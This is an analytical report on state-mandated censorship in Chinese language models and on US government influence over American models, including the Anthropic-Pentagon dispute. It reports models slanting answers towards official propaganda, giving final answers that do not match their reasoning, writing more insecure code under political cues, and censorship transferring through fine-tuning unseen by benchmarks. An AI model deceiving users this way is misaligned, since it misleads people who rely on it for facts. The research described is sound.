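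The 2025 campaign mostly targeted fraud and deception, but it also covered political content. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of the results in Beijing, which says that the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and that companies including 360, a security firm, became more accurate at "blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content". This evidence is unusually direct because the regulator itself credits its campaign with changes to training data and filters. Pan and Xu also cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on audits in which CAC teams concentrated on how models answered politically sensitive questions.

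A four-month campaign that began on 30 April 2026 dealt more directly with the models, targeting registration, safety reviews and the security of training datasets, among other things, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) links Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu (the company behind MiniMax) and DeepSeek to the first results, which the CAC announced on 6 July. An automated summary in the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives totals of over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps removed or penalised. It doesn't count political content separately, so the totals are a better measure of the regulator's activity than of censorship.

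### The government's reasons

Article 1 of the Interim Measures lists their purposes as promoting the "healthy development" of generative AI, preserving national security and the public interest, and protecting the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight and to supervising generative AI in a "tolerant and cautious" way. When the 2026 campaign began, a CAC official defended it in similar terms, as vital to the orderly growth of AI services and the protection of users.

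Much of the text fits this justification. The Measures also prohibit discrimination by race, sex or age, protect privacy and require providers to prevent children from becoming addicted. People in China have as much reason as anyone to want protection from deepfakes. The justification is weaker for the political bans, because it rests on "national security" and "social stability", terms that the government defines. Article 7 also requires providers to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data, which is hard to reconcile with removing what censors dislike. Even if the other provisions protect people, the political bans fit Glasius's definition of an authoritarian practice when they apply to people in China.

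### What Pan and Xu found

The most careful early measurement of this censorship's effects is a February 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus by Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton. They compared four Chinese models with five American ones. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and a version of Llama 2 with its restrictions removed.

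Pan and Xu drew their 145 questions from three records of what the Chinese government suppresses or would rather not discuss: a list of events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. They put every question to each model in 100 separate conversations, in random order, in both simplified Chinese and English. But they tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese and could not obtain the full 100 conversations at each setting.

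In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

The difference in accuracy is less clear-cut. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about George Orwell's *1984*, for example, had to identify it as a novel and name its author. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were both at 8.32%, within the GPT models' range. BaiChuan's figure may be low partly because it answered so seldom.

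The completely inaccurate answers took three forms: refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In refutation, the model disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as such, and that everyone should obey the law. In avoidance, the model left out the main point. One answer about internet censorship explained that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. In a case of fabrication, a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

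Fabrication is the hardest of these to interpret. A developer who wanted to conceal Liu Xiaobo would be unlikely to do it by describing him as Japanese, and models often invent details about people who rarely appear in their training text. Pan and Xu accept that a completely inaccurate answer can come from either filtering or sparse knowledge. Censorship could also cause the error indirectly, if censors had removed most Chinese writing about Liu and left little about him in the training text.

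### Could something other than the rules explain the gap?

Chinese models might refuse more because they learn from different text. The Chinese internet has its own slang and platforms, and censors have removed a great deal from it. Pan and Xu reasoned that if the text were the main cause, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Training text therefore probably explains some of the gap between Chinese and American models, but not most of it. It also affects American models, since Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Chinese state media appears in text used to train them too.

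Chinese developers might also have had less money and computing power, or customers who wanted something different. Either should affect answers on every subject. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, which covered less sensitive topics that the censored Chinese search engine Baidu covers openly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on those questions.

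This result is strong evidence against explanations based on money or customers. It is weaker evidence against the training text as a cause, because censors target writing about sensitive subjects, and a model trained on what remains would be ignorant of those subjects in particular. The phrases that Pan and Xu used to detect refusals include "I do not know", so some answers that look like obedience may reflect ignorance. The state would be responsible either way, but a model could be ignorant without its developer having done anything to comply.

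The last comparison is between Chinese models released before and after the Interim Measures took effect. The only earlier model in the study, a version of ChatGLM, refused 10% of questions, while the three later ones refused between 32% and 60%. American models' refusal rates hardly changed over the same period. This pattern would fit an effect of the rules, but it depends on a single early model. ChatGLM also has academic origins, which Pan and Xu mention as another possible reason it refused fewer questions.

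Pan and Xu are cautious about causal claims because they observed existing models and could not assign some developers to work under the rules and others to work without them. They also used one wording for each question, although a model may respond differently to Ai Weiwei the "artist" and Ai Weiwei the "pro-democracy activist". With only four Chinese models in the sample, three of them from 2023, the averages depend a good deal on which companies were included.

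### What has changed in newer models

Researchers often distinguish "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades or deflects the question. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to questions about Taiwan. Chinese models seem to have moved from hard towards soft censorship, and their answers often go beyond evasion and include arguments for the government's position.

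Ozerov asked recent models from several countries hundreds of political questions about China and published the results in October 2026. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but frequently endorsed official positions, though not always. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation. Chinese models took Beijing's side more in Chinese than in English, and generally less when Ozerov told them they were working for a company in the United States.

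Ozerov's measure of "pro-China lean" rises when a model agrees with the government, whether or not the government is right, so it isn't comparable with Pan and Xu's error rates. A falling refusal rate can also look like liberalisation when the new answers are less informative than refusals, which at least show users that something is missing. Refusals may have fallen because the national standard penalises models that refuse too many questions about China. Competition may also have contributed, because customers dislike chatbots that decline to talk.

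The pattern persists in other tests. The German AI company Aleph Alpha tried 967 sensitive topics on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot and got balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The rest were official doctrine, diversions or refusals. anoni.net's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) reports that even a downloadable Qwen model from 2026 censored its answers to 98 of 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's list. That count comes from a company that publishes an uncensored version of the model.

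Censorship meant for Chinese politics also affects answers about other countries. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then turned to China's commitment to peace "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The table shows how often material about China largely or entirely replaced the answer on the ten most sensitive topics, and how often answers to questions about Taiwan failed in a similar way.

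| Model | Sensitive topics, English | Sensitive topics, Mandarin | All questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |

The subject of a question affected the models' answers far more than the country's relations with Beijing did. The models generally answered questions about food or geography normally, except when they concerned Taiwan. Qwen introduced the island's cuisine by insisting that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Even GLM-5, which did best on Taiwan, failed half of the questions about it. Qwen was among the better models on other countries but the worst of the four on Taiwan, so a single censorship score would misdescribe it.

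For three of the four models, language made a much larger difference here than Pan and Xu had found. This may be partly because CEIAS counted diversions, while Pan and Xu's language test counted refusals. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because CEIAS asked each question once per language and had Claude, an American model, score the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions.

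Liu and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on ten models, changing only whether a political request was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. General caution can't explain the difference, because a generally cautious model would refuse the same request about as often in any setting.

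Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request involved organising people and which side it took. Organising had the larger effect, and the Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse help with mobilising people even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Research on Chinese social media in the early 2010s had found the same priority among human censors, who often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that could help people act together. The models are cruder, because they also refuse some criticism that involves no organising. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments can't show whether regulation, training text or a developer's own choices produced the pattern. However, its resemblance to the state's priorities makes coincidence unlikely.

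### Filters on the developers' own services

Some censorship happens before the model can reply. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will assist with information operations, compares requests about ordinary political claims with requests about claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Ten of the 19 models complied almost as often with the China-critical requests, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the China-critical requests. Its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts at its API. Even if Kimi would have accepted all of them, the filter would explain less than half of the 64-point gap, so most of the gap probably comes from the model itself.

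The questions that filters of this kind block are often harmless. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes three DeepSeek models that refused the same five questions about the accounts of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company, apparently because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals occurred in only 18 of 23,736 attempts. DeepSeek also declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect the cause was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

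On consumer apps, a filter may act after the answer has begun. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes how a group of researchers asked DeepSeek in November 2026, in Spanish, whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The app displayed the model's reasoning as it found 29 search results, opened five pages, including reports of accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism", and started to summarise them. In two cases during the group's tests of nine models, text appeared on the screen and then vanished. In Pan and Xu's manual tests, Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a new topic and erasing the whole conversation from the user's history.

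Pan and Xu's main figures come from APIs, so they don't include erased conversations or the suspension of accounts after repeated forbidden questions. A person using a Chinese company's app in China may therefore face more censorship than the published refusal rates show. In the financial test, the newer Kimi K2.6 refused none of the questions, but they reached it through an intermediary, and Moonshot's own service might have blocked some of them.

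## Does the censorship remain when a Chinese model is run abroad?

Much of the censorship remains, because a download leaves behind the developer's filters and system prompt but not the effects of pretraining and post-training. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machines does stop sending data to China. DeepSeek's privacy policy states that the company stores users' personal data there, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* alleges that the data passes through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. Several US agencies and states have barred staff from using DeepSeek on official devices, and Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan have similar policies. The weights themselves do not raise this concern about data. Amazon, which offers R1 on its own cloud,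 told ChinaFile that it does not share customers' questions or the model's answers with developers.

### What DeepSeek's weights contain

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, measured the censorship built into DeepSeek's R1. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any question that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored.

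R1's censorship rate on that set is 100% by design. A fairer test used 2,880 new questions spread evenly over 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's 1958–1962 campaign that ended in famine, it censored two-thirds of the questions. The topics are among the most sensitive in China, so the rates are weak evidence of how R1 handles ordinary politics.

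Only 2.7% of the censored answers in the large set were refusals. The rest were stock statements praising China or its policies. R1 also left its usual written reasoning blank. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports blank reasoning in 96% of R1's refusals, but also in some short, harmless answers. Blank reasoning therefore suggests censorship without proving it.

Naseh and colleagues then put the large set to R1 in other languages and to related models.

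| Model | Language | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100% (by design) |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so most of R1's extra censorship probably came from later training rather than from the pretraining text. The six smaller models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Their low censorship rates may explain why ChinaFile says running DeepSeek locally is an effective way to avoid most of the censorship. The full R1 is far too large for a home computer, so many people who ran DeepSeek at home were probably using one of the smaller models.

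Censorship can still pass from one model to another through training data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 further questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

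### The official service and the download compared

Filters on the official service seem to account for a small part of R1's censorship. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at the University of Southern California sent 646 politically sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025. According to ChinaFile, the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk", for under 2% of the questions. In over 11% of cases, the final answer did not match the model's reasoning or the question. Running a downloaded copy would avoid the error messages but probably not the mismatches. Moonshot seems to filter more heavily, since its API blocked over a quarter of the China-critical requests in *InfoOps Bench*.

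The downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was in some ways more censored than the chatbot on Moonshot's international website. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues put the same questions to that chatbot and to the model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The Hugging Face version had no internet access and kept closely to official positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The chatbot searched the internet and gave balanced answers to some of these questions, citing Human Rights Watch and the US Department of Homeland Security. On other questions, it began to draw on foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

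Colville and colleagues think the search results caused the difference. If so, the official service's search engine made the model's answers less restricted than its training alone would have, and the service's filter then restricted them again. A foreign company that downloads Kimi gets neither the search engine nor the filter, so how restricted the model's answers are depends on what the company connects it to.

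This was a small, qualitative comparison. The researchers generally asked each question three times and judged the answers themselves. They work for the China Media Project, a US-based group that studies Chinese media. A Swedish government agency that counters foreign influence operations funded the study. A larger experiment by Liu and colleagues provides some support, since the extra refusals on requests about China also appeared among open-weight models. They caution that they could not separate the model's behaviour from that of the service around it.

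### The US government's tests

In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Most of the 19 benchmarks concerned ability, cost and security, but for one part of the evaluation CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and calculated the average share of party talking points that each model's answers agreed with.

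The underlying rates are smaller than the ratio makes them sound. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. These rates measure agreement with propaganda, not refusals to answer.

In November 2025 CAISI ran an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI called it "highly censored" in Chinese, on a par with R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites independent figures from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai that also show R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled release up to then. CAISI warns against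 comparing the Kimi scores with those in its earlier DeepSeek report, because it had added questions and talking points.

CAISI's low English score for Kimi seems to conflict with what Colville and colleagues saw on Hugging Face. The most likely reason is that Colville's team concentrated on a few subjects on which Beijing is least flexible, while CAISI averaged over a larger set of questions.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, and that tests of the developer's API might give different results. If they tested models the same way in 2025, that year's propaganda scores describe what a foreign company would get by running the weights itself.

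The evaluator is part of the US Commerce Department, which has a stake in the result. When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among its tasks. The test also checks for only one government's talking points, so it would not detect an American model that repeated Washington's.

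Even so, CAISI's results seem to be more than simple advocacy. CAISI reported that Kimi was relatively uncensored in three of four languages, which did little to support Lutnick's case. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Researchers with no tie to the US government have also found that Chinese models follow the party line more in Chinese than in English.

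The official evidence on propaganda is getting old. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no results on party narratives, nor does *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### Attempts to train the censorship out

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version of R1 within weeks of the original and named it R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts in several languages and trained R1 further on them. Naseh and colleagues tried their 10,030 questions on R1 1776 and found no censored answers.

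R1 1776's new answers were less accurate than those the original R1 could already give. Naseh and colleagues got the original to answer nearly all of the same questions, then had two OpenAI models judge which version's replies were more accurate. One judge chose the original in 58% of comparisons and the other in 62.5%. In one reply, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a democratic manifesto. AI judges make mistakes, but the result suggests that R1 had kept most of the facts and that its post-training had only stopped it from stating them. Perplexity's retraining undid this but seems to have introduced some errors.

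A model that answers every question can still slant its answers. Colville and colleagues tested several models retrained by other developers for such slant and found none entirely free of official Chinese narratives. Some reverted to the party line when a sensitive question contained a typing error. They also cite research in which a "de-censored" model became censored again after someone compressed it to run on cheaper hardware, so test results for the full-sized model may not apply to the version a company installs.

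Their strict standard counts "soft propaganda", which includes playing down criticism of China or presenting it as biased. One of their examples is a chatbot that kept recommending a Xinjiang study tour run by two universities, although they could not establish that the university it named had ties to Xinjiang's government. Some American models might well fail a test like that. The reversions are stronger evidence, because the same model gave a balanced answer and an official one to almost identical questions.

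### Products built on Chinese models

Many developers retrain Chinese models for their own purposes. In the first half of 2025, Qwen models were the base for 39% of the retrained models on Hugging Face, according to Colville and colleagues. In October and November that year, people downloaded one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, more than 9.5 million times and built over 2,800 other models on it, including a Brazilian legal research platform and a chatbot for Ugandan languages.

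Qwen2.5 will discuss the Tiananmen killings in several languages, but it follows the party line on Tibet. Abeja, a Japanese company backed by Google and Nvidia, used Qwen2.5 to build a Japanese model and has received 100 million yen in government grants to develop AI. When Colville and colleagues asked Abeja's model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it eventually answered in Chinese. In one reply, it stated that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Its answer about the islands that Japan controls and China claims depended on the name used in the question. The Japanese name, "Senkaku", led it to mention Japan's control, but adding the Chinese name, "Diaoyu", led it to claim that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times.

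The Malaysian company Zetrix built NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, on DeepSeek-V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff. When asked in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer, but when "its" was misspelt as "it's", it answered that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Zetrix also added its own controls. When a user asked how to protect their rights as a gay person, NurAI replied that such conduct is "not permissible according to Islamic teachings".

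Local retraining can add one state's preferences without removing another's. Colville and colleagues found that a model built on Qwen2.5 by a university in the United Arab Emirates gave facts about Emirati abuses in Yemeni prisons when answering in English, but called the same information unreliable when answering in Arabic.

Calling any of these models "Chinese", or Abeja's simply "Japanese", leaves out part of what shapes its answers. Bespoke Labs, a California start-up, builds on both Qwen and DeepSeek. Its models would normally count as American in Epoch AI's database, yet most of those that Colville and colleagues tested still followed Chinese official narratives. A buyer would learn more from knowing which base model a product uses, how its maker retrained it and who hosts it than from a national label.

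Buyers often can't find out whether a product uses a Chinese model, because many Chinese open-weight licences let a company rename a model without disclosing its origin. The European Union's AI Act focuses on telling people that they are dealing with an AI, rather than which one. It also places heavier duties on a company that substantially retrains a model than on one that only offers it to the public. Colville and colleagues point out that this gives companies a reason to leave a Chinese model's training as it is. They want the EU to require disclosure of the base model, which would be a small burden on developers.

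### Why censorship has not stopped adoption

Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% in about eight months after R1's release, by CAISI's count. In 2023 observers had expected censorship to hold Chinese models back. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that because of it they were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT". Kimi K2 Thinking spread more slowly than R1, with a tenth as many downloads a month after release.

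Estimates of business use in the United States vary widely. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm a16z, told The Economist that 80% of the start-ups approaching his firm use a Chinese open model. Ramp, a financial services company, calculates that 0.1% of American businesses subscribe to DeepSeek. Both figures could be roughly right, because Ramp's excludes companies that download the weights or rent them through Amazon without a DeepSeek subscription, and start-ups seeking investment are not typical businesses.

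Price and availability explain much of the appeal of Chinese models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 offered coding ability similar to that of leading American models for as little as a quarter of the cost. Zhipu released it a day after the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models. Customers can lose access to a hosted model overnight in this way, but they keep a model they have downloaded.

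Most businesses also have no reason to ask about Tiananmen Square. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology website VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that customers are more likely to ask a company's chatbot where their order is. One Reddit user wrote more bluntly that China's "internal matters are not mine". The argument is sound for this kind of work. CEIAS found that Chinese models generally gave clear answers on economics and technology, and DeepSeek's refusals to discuss a liquor company's accounts were rare exceptions.

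Political training may also affect the code a model writes. CEIAS describes research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Politically sensitive context, such as a note that the software was for use in Tibet, made severe flaws up to 50% more likely, even though the coding task had nothing to do with politics. If that is a relative increase, the rate would rise to a little under 30%. Few programmers would trigger the effect, and it could be an unchecked side effect of training the model to react badly to certain words, rather than deliberate sabotage. Still, a company can't assume that political training affects only political answers.

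Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, makes this point more broadly in ChinaFile, arguing that censorship shapes the training data and so introduces false information on nonpolitical subjects too. Apart from CrowdStrike's result, there is little evidence of this. The worry about downstream products is better founded when people use a chatbot to learn about the world, as students, journalists and policy analysts do. Someone who opens DeepSeek's own app at least knows whose model it is, but a Malaysian who asks NurAI about Taiwan may mistake the reply for religious guidance, because its answer in Malay attributed the one-China principle to an "Islamic perspective".

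## How much influence does the US government have over American models?

China requires companies to censor their models, but no US federal statute controls what a company's public chatbot says about politics. Such a law would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government control. The federal government has more influence as a customer. It sets conditions for the models its agencies buy, and in 2026 it tried to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

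### The order against "woke AI"

The main federal rule on the content of models' answers is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It covers only models that federal agencies procure. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

The administration argued that Americans will increasingly learn and get information through AI, so an ideology built into a model can distort what they read. Trump singled out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive of these ideologies and gave three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made such images for other races. A third produced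 an answer saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The first example matches Google's Gemini. In February 2024 users posted pictures from its image generator that showed Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The feature had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. The administration was therefore right that a developer's tuning choices had produced false history. But public ridicule had already led Google to suspend the generation of images of people, about three weeks after the feature's launch and 17 months before the order.

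Under the order, agencies may buy only models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. An ideologically neutral model is a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the last condition by disclosing its system prompt or evaluations, so the order restricts slant less when it is disclosed.

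The two principles can conflict. Trump's definition of DEI in AI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study and disagree about both concepts, and a truthful answer about American housing or policing may have to discuss them. A cautious vendor could read the order as a reason to avoid them.

### What vendors have to show

On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on how agencies should apply the order. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. Its wording of the neutrality principle leaves out "such as DEI", so it reads more like a ban on slant in any direction.

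Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. For some uses, such as a chatbot for the public, an agency can also request the system prompt, a list of the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It can ask which training took place abroad and what the developer changed to comply with any government other than the US federal government. That would include changes made to comply with China's content rules and, read literally, with the laws of American states. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights.

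If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. New contracts must include these terms, but agencies need to add them to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending those contracts.

Vought exempted national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. He still encouraged agencies to apply the principles to these systems where they could. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to a model they obtain under a free open-source licence, but they should check it before use. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget director extends it.

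### Objections and effects

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) welcomes the principles but doubts that agencies will enforce them. A budget office memo from April 2025 requires independent evaluation of the AI systems that agencies acquire, but the later M-26-04 has no such requirement for language models and relies on vendors' own scores. Complaints about a model's answers may also go only to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them.

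Hickok also argues that language models cannot establish facts and only reflect patterns in their training text. This is too strong for current models, many of which can look up sources and check them. But agencies would still need a way to measure truthfulness on disputed subjects, and Vought left most of that to them and their vendors.

Grok is Hickok's main example of weak enforcement. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained to the budget office that Grok's output had included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points of Holocaust deniers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". By late March 2026, Hickok writes, the administration had imposed no such repercussions on xAI. Grok remained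 on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with more than three million users. The likely legal excuse is that xAI signed its 18-month contract in September 2025, before the memo. Even so, the neutrality rule would not be neutral if officials enforced it only against companies they dislike.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the order has changed any model's answers. Hickok gives no example of a changed answer, and notes that the public can't see the versions companies supply to the government or the results of official tests. Comparing public models before and after the order wouldn't show whether it caused any change, because developers had other reasons to work on political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their own models for political bias in the autumn of 2025, between the order and the memo. They may have done so to win federal contracts or to answer complaints from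 ordinary customers.

The contracts bring in little money. xAI charges 42 cents per agency and OpenAI charged $1. Companies presumably accept these prices to gain a foothold in government and the goodwill of officials, and they could lose both by displeasing the administration.

### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about the use of a model rather than the content of its answers. The undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, show that the company and the Pentagon had worked together closely. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

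National security customers got Claude Gov, a version with looser terms than the public one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means to enforce the limits.

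In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to the whole industry. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Dario Amodei defended the restrictions on surveillance and weapons on different grounds. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so requiring only that its use be "lawful" would be a weak protection. On weapons, the company believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

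Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

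### The punishment

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with the company.

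The government's measures against Anthropic went well beyond choosing another supplier. For example, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) said in a preliminary ruling in March that the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and that a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

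In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. One of the laws it used defines the term as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon had never applied the label to an American company. Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already begun to remove or block Claude.

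### The government's defence

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, had attacked the department through the press and had questioned the use of Claude in a current operation.

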